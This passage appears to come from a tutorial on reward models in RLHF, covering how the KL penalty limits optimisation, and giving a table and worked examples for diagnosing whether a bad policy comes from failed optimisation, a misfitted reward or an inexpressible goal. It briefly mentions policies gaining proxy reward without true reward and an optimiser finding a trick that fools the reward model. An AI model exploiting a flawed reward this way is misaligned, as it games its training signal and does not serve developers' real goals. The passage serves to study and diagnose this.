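The learned models lost their advantage with longer training, as the true reward stopped rising earlier and sometimes fell. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own reward, but not in true reward.

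The KL penalty makes small reward gaps a problem even for a perfect optimiser. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives the poor and good answers equally often, the optimal policy under S gives the good answer only 52% of the time, and longer training would not raise that figure. By contrast, best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so with S it would choose the good answer whenever it appeared among the samples.

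### Three diagnoses of a bad policy

If a trained policy is bad, this form of reward may be unable to express the goal, the reward model may have learned the wrong reward, or training may have failed to find the policy that the reward favours. Lambert and Calandra recommend studying one part of the process at a time while holding the others fixed, and this can separate the three explanations.

The developer needs a better policy for comparison. One way to get it is to fine-tune a copy of the reference model on answers that people have written or chosen, so that its probabilities are known. If the copy cannot reproduce those answers, the policy model is too small. Otherwise, the developer computes the average learned reward minus the KL penalty for the better policy and for the trained one:

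| Which policy scores higher on the training objective? | Could another reward of the same form favour the better policy? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| the better policy | not needed yet | failed optimisation |
| the trained policy | yes | misfitted reward |
| the trained policy | no | inexpressible goal |

Reward model S shows why the test has to include the KL penalty. Suppose training stops when the policy gives the good answer 51% of the time, which has an average reward of 0.995 and almost no penalty. A policy that always gives the good answer has an average reward of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.69. At $\beta=0.001$, that policy scores 0.999 after the penalty, which is higher than the trained policy's score, so the optimisation failed. At $\beta=0.1$, it scores 0.931, which is lower than the trained policy's score, so the developer should change the reward or the penalty.

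The question in the middle column is harder to answer. For step rewards in a small environment, Abel and colleagues' linear program can answer it. For a single target policy with a KL penalty, the inverse formula gives a suitable reward, as long as the target gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference model. The developer can then train the reward network directly on that reward's values. If the network learns them, the problem was in the comparisons; otherwise, its features are too poor to represent the reward.

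A reward model cannot express the delivery robot's goal when accidents are capped at 5% and there is no KL penalty. If it deducts 40 parcels for each accident, always hurrying scores 6.8 and hurrying on 62.5% of shifts scores 6.5. No other deduction would make hurrying on 62.5% of shifts the only best policy.

A policy can have more than one of these faults. If the better policy scores higher on the training objective, the optimisation has failed, but the reward may still be wrong for other policies that training has not yet reached. The developer should repeat the test after improving the optimisation, because a stronger optimiser may find answers like the trick that fooled the reward model.
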